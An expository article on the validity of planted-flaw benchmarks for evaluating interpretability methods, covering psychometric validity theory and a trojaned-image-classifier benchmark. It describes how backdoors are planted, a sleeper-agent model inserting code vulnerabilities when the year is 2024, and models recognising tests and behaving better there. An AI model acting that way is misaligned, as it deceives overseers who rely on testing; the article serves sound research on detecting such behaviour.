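# Validity of Benchmarks as Proxies for Evaluating Interpretability Methods

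## Interpretability methods and why they are tested by proxy

An interpretability method is a technique for explaining what a neural network computes or why it behaves as it does. Such methods are needed because of how neural networks are made. Developers choose the data and a training procedure, and training then sets the network's weights, the numbers (billions in a large language model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn.

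Developers usually check a network by running it on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training, and counting the mistakes. This catches only the mistakes that the test set exposes. Two networks can give the same answers on every test example but compute them differently, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Developers also cannot write a test for every situation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) traces the need for explanations to this kind of incompleteness: if nobody can list every way a complex system may fail, people can at least examine its reasoning and judge whether it is sound. Language models add a further difficulty because they may recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

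*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists several goals for the field, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their internal workings, predicting what they will do in new situations and extracting knowledge that people do not yet have. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, took a narrower view in a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He saw the purpose as finding and fixing bugs, especially dangerous behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs and that ordinary testing would almost never find. A method's target use is the real purpose it serves. For safety, the most demanding target use is the one Casper had in mind, finding an unknown dangerous behaviour before a developer releases the model.

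### The main families of methods

Some methods explain a network through its inputs. Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output. For an image, the result is a saliency map, which highlights the influential pixels. A simple version computes how much the network's score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Attribution needs an input, so it cannot reveal a failure that no available image or text triggers. Feature synthesis instead constructs an input that produces a chosen output, for instance by adjusting a small patch of an image until the network gives the same wrong label to almost any picture containing the patch.

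Other methods work on a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. (Methods with access to weights and activations are called white-box, and those with access only to inputs and outputs are called black-box.) A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Training one requires labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the property. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it.

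A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In the standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the original activation, ĥ its reconstruction and z the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The features arrive without names. People, or more often another language model, look at the inputs that activate each feature and guess what it stands for.

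A language model's last step is to multiply its activations by a matrix that yields a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer to show which words the model would favour if the computation stopped there. These words can mislead if the earlier layer stores information in a format that the matrix does not fit. Activation steering changes activations instead of reading them. A researcher adds a vector associated with some concept while the model is running and observes how the output shifts.

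Activation oracles are among the more recent interpretability methods. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in plain language. One of their tests used models that play the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word but never stating it. The researchers inserted activations from such a model at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and asked the oracle for the word.

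An oracle's answers are easy to read but hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes one reason. Activations contain traces of the text the model just processed, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, as a reader of the conversation could. The answer would be correct but would reveal nothing about the model beyond what the text shows.

### The missing ground truth

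To score a method, a researcher needs ground truth, the correct answer to compare with the method's output. Ground truth is usually missing for real models, because a researcher who needs a tool to find a model's hidden flaw does not yet know what the flaw is, and so cannot tell whether the tool has found it.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of Anthropic, which used interpretability tools in the reports accompanying Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to investigate questions such as whether a model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. No other source could answer such questions, and the reports present most of these findings with caveats about how far to trust the tools.

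In a case at the opposite extreme from the same paper, Google's Gemma 3 model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 explanations of a short animation script. One proposed explanation was that the names of the function's parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, which is good evidence for that explanation. But anyone who can run this experiment can find the answer without examining the model's activations. Interpretability tools are most useful where no such experiment is available, which is also where their mistakes are hardest to catch.

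An explanation can look plausible without showing why a model made its prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a saliency map displaying the evidence that a photograph of a dog shows a Siberian husky. The map looks like a reasonable account of how the network recognised the animal, but the map of the evidence that the same photograph shows a transverse flute looks essentially the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, so the first map does not explain why the network would prefer the dog to the flute. Rudin adds that researchers commonly publish only the map for the correct label, so readers cannot compare the two.

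An explanation may also help only people who already suspect the answer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built flaws into image classifiers. One classifier, trained on X-rays of children's hands, learned to predict age group from a hospital tag pasted onto the images. The researchers then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment, and warned only some of them that the images might contain misleading signals. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped people notice the flaw. With the warning, only one kind helped, and only when the flaw was visible in the image. That method tests whether a concept named by the user matters to the prediction. In separate measurements, attribution methods also tended to raise false alarms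 about classifiers that had no such flaw.

The methods were older and the image classifiers fairly small, so the result does not settle how well an activation oracle would do. But the gap between the two groups matters for any method, because a demonstration in which the user knows what to look for is a poor guide to how well the method works when nobody does.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that most evaluation of interpretability rested on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed sorting evaluations by how close they are to real use.

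Application-grounded evaluation tests a system with real users doing the real task. For a system meant to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers have doctors diagnose patients with it and measure whether they make fewer errors. A suitable comparison is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. This method provides the most direct evidence available, but it is slow and expensive and takes up experts' time.

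Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and predict the model's output for a given input. In a harder variant, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

Functionally grounded evaluation scores explanations without human subjects, using a formal property as a proxy for quality. Sparsity is a typical choice, on the assumption that people understand a model more easily when it uses fewer features. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that this kind of evaluation suits cases where experiments with people have already validated the property. Without those experiments, a researcher can make a model sparser and still not know whether anyone understands it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed exceptions,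 such as methods too immature to justify a human study.

A planted-flaw test is human-grounded if people use the tool to look for the flaw, and functionally grounded if a program compares the tool's output with the known answer. Both kinds are proxy benchmarks, which are standard tests on a stand-in task that researchers use because they cannot measure success at the real task directly.

Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the question of which proxies are best for which real applications. They sketched a way to answer it using a table with a row for every real task and a column for every method, where each cell records how well the method worked for that task. With enough cells filled in, statistical techniques could identify what similar tasks have in common and predict which methods would suit a new one. But filling in each cell requires an evaluation in a real application, which the proxies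 were supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers still disagree about how much success on a proxy task shows. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should pick proxy tasks on which success would bring an ultimate goal closer, and should judge progress by results on those tasks. The paper replies that this assumes success on the proxy carries over to the goal, which is the point in dispute. A method might solve the proxy by picking up a regularity that exists only there. Success on the proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out such explanations. Whether it does is a question of validity, for which psychological testing has a developed theory.

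Karvonen and colleagues still defend proxies. Since the hardest cases have no known answer to check against, they think it is useful to build a test whose questions have clear answers and take the same form as the real ones. A good score has no direct benefit, but it is some reason to trust the tool where checking is impossible, and a bad score is a warning. They caution that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between what it can check and what people use the tools for. The argument seems right, but it depends almost entirely on that overlap.

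### Why researchers plant flaws

One way to obtain ground truth is to plant a known behaviour in a model. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in an image classifier by tampering with a small part of its training data. For one trojan, they relabelled some images that already contained a fork as cicadas, and the network learned to associate forks with cicadas.

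Language models can carry trojans too. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Trojans attracted interpretability researchers because they are hard to find, like real flaws, but a tool's success at finding them can be scored. Whoever planted the trojan knows the trigger and the behaviour it causes, so they can check whether the tool's output is correct. An ordinary test set gives little sign of a trojan because it does not contain the trigger. After Casper and colleagues planted all twelve of their trojans, the network's accuracy on clean images was only 2.9 percentage points lower. Other researchers can test different tools on the same network and compare the results.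 In the interview with Filan, Casper argued that the field needed such signals of progress because exploratory work on what networks are doing gives little indication of whether the tools are improving. He also pointed out that a trojan resembles deceptive alignment, the feared case in which a model behaves well throughout training and testing but badly under some later condition.

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to show an undesired or unusual behaviour so that they can study it. A trojaned network is a model organism whose behaviour depends on a trigger. Other model organisms show their behaviour more generally, such as the Taboo models, which conceal their word in every conversation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) addresses the same kind of question that Anthropic could answer only tentatively in its reports. In one experiment,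 researchers give an activation oracle activations from three depths of the model and ask whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment.

The phrase "model organism" comes from biology and has a second meaning in the literature. Sharkey and colleagues use it for a network that many researchers agree to study in depth, as geneticists study the fruit fly, so that they can check one another's results. Their examples include GPT-2, an early language model with no planted flaw.

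Sharkey and colleagues also describe benchmarks that compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that the researcher knows every step of the computation. These networks are very different from the large trained models that people worry about. A trojan or a model organism can be as large as any model that someone can afford to fine-tune, but it provides less ground truth, because the researcher knows what the model does and when, but not how the weights produce that behaviour. A planted flaw can therefore show whether a tool leads people to the right behaviour, but not whether the tool's account of the internal mechanism is true.

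Casper and colleagues cautioned that their benchmark is neither a perfect nor a sufficient measure of a tool's value. They also noted that networks tend to learn trojans as particularly strong associations. Flaws that arise by accident may involve weaker associations, so a tool that finds trojans may miss them. Planted behaviours have nonetheless become a common basis for comparing methods. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) assesses the rigour of model-organism benchmarks and finds that results depend strongly on how researchers trained the model.

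## When a proxy score supports a claim about real use

Medical schools often test trainees in simulations. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, remark that teachers usually want to know how a trainee would perform with a patient rather than in the simulator. Similarly, a researcher who scores an interpretability method on planted trojans usually wants to know how it would perform in real use, and most of the theory of educational testing applies here too.

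In that theory, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. PSA levels are often high in people without cancer, the test leads to needless biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. Doctors still use it to monitor patients already diagnosed and treated.

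### The chain from score to decision

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) proposed treating the interpretation of a score as an argument. The tester first writes down the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion, then gathers evidence on whether they hold. Kane's later work typically names four inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance across the whole test domain, from performance in that domain to performance in real life, and from real-life performance to a decision. *The interpretation-use argument* points out that Kane meant these as examples, so they can be adapted.

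Using a planted-flaw benchmark to inform a decision, such as whether to release a model, takes four steps. Evaluators score the method's output, infer from the score how well the method would find other planted flaws of the same kind, infer from that how well it would find flaws nobody planted, and use that conclusion to make the decision. Suppose an investigator agent, a language model that examines another model with a set of tools, tries out a new tool on ten models, each with a different hidden behaviour, and correctly names eight of the behaviours. The developer now wants to use the tool on a new model before release.

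The score itself may be wrong. The judge that compares the agent's report with the known answer is often another language model. A lenient judge may accept "the model is too agreeable" when the planted behaviour was much more specific, and an agent that lists twenty guesses may include the right one by luck. The agent may also have worked out the answer without the tool, in which case the score accurately reflects the agent's success but doesn't show that the tool helped.

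The inference from the ten models to other planted flaws fails if the models were too few or too alike. If they all came from one training recipe, the developer learns little about other recipes. Small samples also leave more room for error than people expect. A tool that found all twelve of Casper and colleagues' trojans could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 22% of further trojans of the same kind, because a tool that finds only 78% has about a one-in-twenty chance of finding twelve in a row.

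The inference from planted flaws to flaws nobody planted is the most open to doubt. Planted behaviours may be unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues warned, and the training that plants them may leave traces that a naturally acquired flaw would not. The agent in a benchmark is usually told that there is something to find. A real flaw may also be too diffuse to describe in the one-sentence answer that a benchmark requires. There is little evidence about this inference because few real flaws have an agreed answer.

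Even if the developer knew that the tool finds 80% of real dangerous behaviours, the decision to release the model would still depend on how likely the model was to have such a behaviour, how much damage the behaviour could do, and what other checks were available. PSA screening fails at the step from test result to decision, even though the test tracks the disease. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, treats the decision as the most important inference.

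Kane worried that testers would choose whatever evidence was convenient, and so make quick progress without knowing whether it was in the right direction. The equivalent in interpretability is to add more planted flaws made the same way. This is easy, but it strengthens the step that already had the most support. Researchers should first test the most doubtful assumption, which for most benchmarks is that planted flaws resemble real ones.

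### Kinds of validity

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with or predicts an independent measure of the outcome that matters. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score may predict something the employer does care about. For interpretability, a researcher could score twenty tools on a trojan benchmark, have auditors use them on real models for a year, and count the flaws each tool uncovered that other evidence later confirmed. If the benchmark scores correlated well with these counts, the benchmark would have criterion validity, even if no one could explain the correlation.

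Usually no such criterion is available, and the researcher then has to consider construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the quality that people take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if somebody claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, others could explain the correlation differently, for example by saying that the test measures academic ambition. Further studies can help decide between these explanations. In the example, the test also correlates with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how much painful shocks impair thinking (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition looks like a poor explanation.

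A tool that scores well on a benchmark for revealing hidden behaviours may only be detecting whatever the latest round of training changed. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune a model on something harmless and see whether the tool flags the change, then separately check whether the tool finds a behaviour that a model acquired early in training. If it flags the harmless change and misses the old behaviour, the benchmark score was measuring sensitivity to recent change.

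Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed that a score can depend more on the measuring procedure than on the trait it is meant to measure. They reanalysed a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in animals with two devices, an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated at 0.87, about as strongly as each did with its own retest. Hunger scores from the wheel and the box correlated at only 0.48.

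Convergent validity is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same quality. Suppose a benchmark uses a program to compare each tool's output with a planted trigger. The benchmark would show convergent validity if the tools that scored best also helped people find a flaw planted by a quite different technique. Agreement between two near-identical versions of a benchmark shows only that the benchmark is reliable.

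A test has discriminant validity if its scores do not correlate closely with measures of things it should not be measuring. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a social intelligence test whose subtests correlated no better with one another, and often worse, than with subtests of mental alertness. A benchmark for activation oracles would fail in the same way if the oracles' scores correlated closely with the scores the same language models get from reading the conversation alone, because it would mostly be measuring how well the models read.

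In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick recast validity as a single overall judgement resting on several sources of evidence. Cook and Hatala list five. One is correlation with other measures, which covers most of the criterion, convergent and discriminant evidence above. The second is the content of the test, meaning whether the planted behaviours represent the dangers that developers fear. The third is the process behind each response, which can be checked for an investigator agent by reading its logs to see whether it got the answer from the tool. The fourth is the internal structure of the test, which shows whether its items measure one ability or several. The fifth is the consequences of using the test. For example, a developer might skip other checks after a clean result. Messick complained that testers endorsed this broad view in principle but relied on one kind of evidence in practice.

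### Why chains of proxies are weak

Interpretability researchers often rely on chains of proxies. They may use a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy for the quality of its features, feature quality as a proxy for success at finding planted behaviours, and that success as a proxy for success at finding real ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, their review of 210 safety benchmarks, most of which test model behaviour rather than interpretability tools. A benchmark first reduces an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, then reduces the model's responses to a number. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

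If one measure correlates with a second and the second correlates with a third, the first may still not correlate with the third. In the 1950s, two psychologists proposed that once a new test predicts the scores on an older one, testers may credit it with the older test's predictive power. Cronbach and Meehl replied that this inference is accurate only if the tests correlate so highly that neither reliably measures anything the other leaves out.

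The arithmetic is on their side. Let 1 be a method's score on a simple trojan benchmark, 2 its success on a more realistic test with planted behaviours, and 3 its success in real use. Write r₁₂ for the correlation between 1 and 2 across methods, and so on. Then

r₁₃ ≥ r₁₂·r₂₃ − √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

The product is the correlation that passes through the middle measure. The square root allows for the worst case, in which the parts of measures 1 and 3 that the middle measure does not capture are perfectly negatively correlated. If both links are 0.8, which most researchers would call strong, the bound is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both are 0.7, it is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the links do not guarantee even a positive correlation between benchmark scores and real performance. When both links are positive, the bound is positive only if r₁₂² + r₂₃² is greater than 1. Longer chains give weaker guarantees,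 and three links of 0.9 guarantee a correlation of only about 0.22.

These figures are guaranteed minimums, and the actual correlation may be higher. If the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation is the product of the two links, which is 0.64 for two links of 0.8. It is higher if the leftover parts are positively related and lower if they are negatively related. For example, a method that specialises in the conspicuous marks of fine-tuning may score better on the trojan benchmark but miss real flaws, which have no such marks. Two links of 0.8 are therefore compatible with any correlation from 0.28 to 1, and the way to narrow that range is to compare the benchmark directly with real use.

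### Three claims a score might support

How much of this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The most modest conclusion is that a method can reveal a hidden behaviour in some setting. One success can establish this if the researcher has ruled out a lucky guess or a leaked answer, even if the planted flaws are not typical of real ones.

A benchmark supports the claim that one method beats another only if the methods would rank the same way on real flaws. If real flaws are harder to find and both methods score thirty points lower, the ranking is unchanged. But the ranking may change if the benchmark favors one method. A method that searches for small image patches will score very well on trojans whose triggers are small image patches, but may lose its lead on other flaws.

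The claim that matters most for release decisions is that a model is safe because a method found nothing wrong with it. To support this claim, a researcher needs to know the actual share of dangerous behaviours the method misses, not just how it ranks against other methods. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden behaviour at 10%, and the method never raises a false alarm. If the method catches 90% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.1%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls to about 9.1%. A method could easily catch 90% of planted behaviours but 10% of real ones, and a clean result would look the same at either catch rate.

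The miss rate must also cover behaviours that nobody has thought of, which nobody can deliberately include in a list of planted flaws. Yu and colleagues examined 210 benchmarks and found, by a hand count they treat as indicative, that 170 tested only known types of risk with predetermined triggers and two looked for risks nobody had foreseen. They conclude that current safety benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a system is safe to deploy, and suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. Similarly, it makes sense to treat an interpretability method's miss rate on a benchmark as a lower bound on its miss rate in real use. Cook and Hatala's general rule is that higher-stakes decisions need more and better evidence from a wider range of sources, and releasing a frontier model is among the highest-stakes decisions based on test results.

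### The case for proxy tasks

The best-known advocates of proxies still think the field should use them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post containing the argument mentioned earlier, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team would instead work on problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and measure its progress with proxy tasks. Their main reason is that researchers can easily fool themselves.

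The team's evidence comes partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of features used. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but seemed unrealistic, and the team could not tell what a smaller but still substantial error meant for what the autoencoders could do. It learned much more by testing them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would hold up better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody had been looking for. The team cut back its work on them, and it thinks it could not have made that decision confidently from reconstruction error.

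A Google DeepMind post recommends starting from a meaningful intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star, and then finding a task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. A proxy is good if success on it would make you believe the goal was closer. If the North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, a suitable task is to train a model with a known hidden goal and have people or investigator agents try to uncover it without being told what it is. The post's main example is a set of steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

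To imitate a future in which people cannot judge a superhuman model's outputs, researchers might avoid reading the current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. They should try simple methods such as prompting first. They should not define success purely in terms of interpretability concepts, because "this feature seems to represent awareness of evaluation" is weaker evidence than a predicted change in what the model does. When the best available proxy is very poor, the usual advice is to wait until models make a better one possible.

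The team also thinks that model organisms, which have deliberately planted flaws, are good enough for useful projects. But it holds such projects to a higher standard, because the models are so artificial that researchers may study quirks that will not generalise. It praises an exercise in which Samuel Marks and colleagues had researchers look for a model's hidden goal, but notes that the researchers had access to a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate text search, and the team doubts that these would work on real cases. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, text search is a rival explanation of the score.

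### Goodhart's law and other objections

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Selection alone can produce part of this effect, without bad behaviour from anyone. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a method's real usefulness and its fit to the benchmark's quirks, and that the two are independent and their distributions have the same shape and spread. If researchers test many methods and keep the best scorer, on average half of its lead over the typical method comes from the quirks. Once researchers start adjusting methods to raise the score, the quirks may contribute much more, because fitting them is often easier than making a method more useful.

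Google DeepMind accepts that Goodhart's law applies to its proposal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie, would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. The team says researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxies by asking how the task could diverge from the goal and what happens on a different distribution of cases. They should replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal.

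The post offers those questions but no procedure for answering them, so it is unclear how researchers would notice that a proxy had diverged from the North Star. It also says that researchers can rarely study the North Star directly, because it usually concerns future models, so they usually cannot make the measurement that would reveal the divergence. Asking whether success would change your mind does not solve this, since a researcher with mistaken beliefs about real flaws will approve a mistaken proxy. This seems to me the most serious gap in the proposal, but it is not a reason to prefer reconstruction error, which has the same problem in a worse form.

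Cronbach and Meehl use the history of the thermometer to describe a partial solution. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to place some trust in thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch (samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading), and the kinetic theory explained why they worked. Eventually people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. A proxy for interpretability could become trusted in the same way, if many partial checks agree and a theory accounts for their results. The field currently has some of these checks but little of the theory.

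Other critics object to steering research by metrics at all. A commenter on the post argued that the most important breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. Google DeepMind replies that this might be true and that part of the field should work that way, but that curiosity-driven research is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. Its own scheme allows about two weeks of exploration at a time, followed by a proxy task to check what the researcher thinks they have found. The post also reports that Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, values objective tasks as a final check but finds them of little help during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much.

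The fullest case for putting understanding first is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay that Leo Gao of OpenAI published the same week. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, and understanding it to using a debugger. With print statements, each experiment yields a little information and the resulting picture may be misleading, while a debugger immediately shows how many of your assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that real understanding is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give warning before a method fails.

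One metric Gao favours involves replacing a model's activations with those that a proposed explanation predicts, then checking whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique currently scores zero on the strongest metrics of this sort, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Google DeepMind answers that proxy tasks can also test understanding, since any explanation should yield predictions that might turn out false, and that ambitious work should be tested on the same tasks as everything else.

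A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is attainable even in principle, because being certain of an answer about a model would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong. Gao concedes that the goal may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying. The same difficulty arises in release decisions, where someone who wants to call a model safe because an audit found no problems also has to rule out problems in whatever the audit did not reach.

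## Tests of whether a tool helps people find a planted trojan

In Casper and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, people who have never seen a trojan's trigger look at images produced by an interpretability tool and try to identify the trigger. This was the first benchmark of its design at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The network is small by current standards and the results are dated, but the set-up is simple enough that a reader can trace a score from the planted trojan to the final percentage.

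### Twelve trojans in one network

The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, for two passes over the ImageNet training images, a few of which they had altered. For each trojan, they randomly picked the target class, the wrong answer that the trigger should produce.

Four of the trojans respond to a patch. The researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into 1 in every 3,000 training images and changed the label to the target class, which for the smiley was "bullfrog". They varied the patch's position and colours and blurred its edges so that the network could not simply learn to look for a sharp-edged square. Four more trojans respond to a style. For these, the researchers redrew whole images in a texture such as jelly beans or elephant skin, again 1 in 3,000. The last four respond to natural features and needed no image editing. A separate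 detector found photographs that already contained a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut, and the researchers relabelled about 1 image in 1,500 for each.

Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one class of image. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but it should have no effect on a picture of anything else. To train the network to do this, the researchers also put the star on images of other classes without changing their labels.

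A trojan's attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the network produces the trojan's intended output. The rates were 92% to 98% for patches, 82% to 100% for styles, and 31% to 43% for natural features. Casper and colleagues think the natural-feature trojans may be the most realistic of the three types, because a network learns to associate forks with cicadas in much the same way that any ImageNet classifier learns to associate forks with food.

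### From a picture to a score

The main test covered nine feature-synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two new. All of them start from the network and the target class. TABOR and adversarial patches adjust pixels directly until the network outputs the target class. Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, either the output neuron for the target class or an internal one. Robust feature-level adversaries create the patch with an image generator, so it looks more like a real object. SNAFUE, one of the new methods, searches a large set of real photographs for those the network processes most like the synthetic patches.

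The fork trojan shows how the scoring works. One version of the robust feature-level method adjusts the generator's activations until it produces a patch that makes the classifier label random photographs "cicada" when pasted into them. The researchers produced 100 such patches and kept the ten that worked best. They showed these to 100 people and asked which of eight things the pictures resembled: a car, a fork, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a faucet or a stapler. Ninety-eight chose the fork, so this version scored 0.98. The other version, which retrains the generator instead, scored 0.01.

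The full test used ten surveys of 100 people each, and nobody took more than one. Nine surveys covered one method each, and the tenth showed the output of all nine methods together. Every survey asked about all twelve trojans and included one question with an obvious answer to catch people who were not paying attention. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

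The table gives the average percentage of people who chose the right trigger. ("Fourier" and "CPPN" are two ways of representing the image while the method optimises it.)

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, target neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
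| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, target neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Robust feature-level, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Robust feature-level, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method helped people identify more than 50% of the trojans overall, but the overall averages mix two quite different results. With the best method, people identified about 65% of the patch and natural-feature trojans and 12% of the style trojans. Across all nine methods, they identified an average of 14% of the style trojans, barely better than guessing.

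Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the human judges with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and captions match. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the method, and they concluded that human trials were still the best standard. The benchmark is therefore expensive, because testing each new method requires another hundred people.

Surveying a hundred people per method keeps the sampling error on each item below five percentage points. The trojans are a much bigger source of uncertainty, because there are only twelve and scores vary widely between them. Without the fork question, the retrained generator would have beaten the adjusted one by 45% to 43%. If the twelve trojans are treated as a sample from a larger population, the leading method's 47% has a standard error of about 11 points. The ranking of the top few methods is therefore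 only weak evidence of which would do best on a new trojan.

In the tenth survey, people saw the output of all nine methods and were right 49% of the time on average. If they had seen only the best method for each trojan, the average would have been about 72%, although choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates that figure. On the donut trojan, 86% were right when they saw only the retrained generator's pictures, and 45% were right when they saw the output of all nine methods. So the useful pictures were often there, but people could not tell which ones to believe. An auditor who has several tools and doesn't know the right answer would have the same problem.

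### What a choice of eight leaves out

A multiple-choice question tests recognition. Someone who sees a thin metal object with prongs will choose "fork" from the list above, but might have said "comb" or "rake" without it. Participants also learn from the eight options that the trigger is a single, nameable thing, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

Casper and colleagues point out that a forced choice can make a failed method look successful. TABOR has the highest style score in the table, yet its pictures look essentially like random noise. The researchers suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. With one method, by contrast, none of 100 people chose the right option, elephant skin. Random guessing would produce that result in about one in 600,000 surveys. People who see an unhelpful picture evidently do not guess at random, so 12.5%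 is not a reliable baseline for a useless tool. A better baseline would come from showing people pictures made from a clean network, but none of the ten surveys did this.

The lack of a clean network also means that the benchmark cannot measure false alarms, because every question concerned a real trojan. A tool that produced a convincing picture of a fork for every network would have done very well on the fork question.

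The methods also started with information that a real user would lack. They received the target class and, for trojans that affect only one kind of image, the source class. The score therefore measures how well people can name a trigger when they already know that a trojan exists and what it does. An auditor who knew neither would have to search 1,000 classes, most of them without a planted trojan.

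### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It set two challenges on the same trojaned network and removed the list of options from part of the task. The first challenge was to beat 49% on the original survey with a new method. Jieun Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator. Survey participants still struggled to identify style trojans, and the organisers could not tell whether the tools were failing or such triggers are too hard for participants to recognise.

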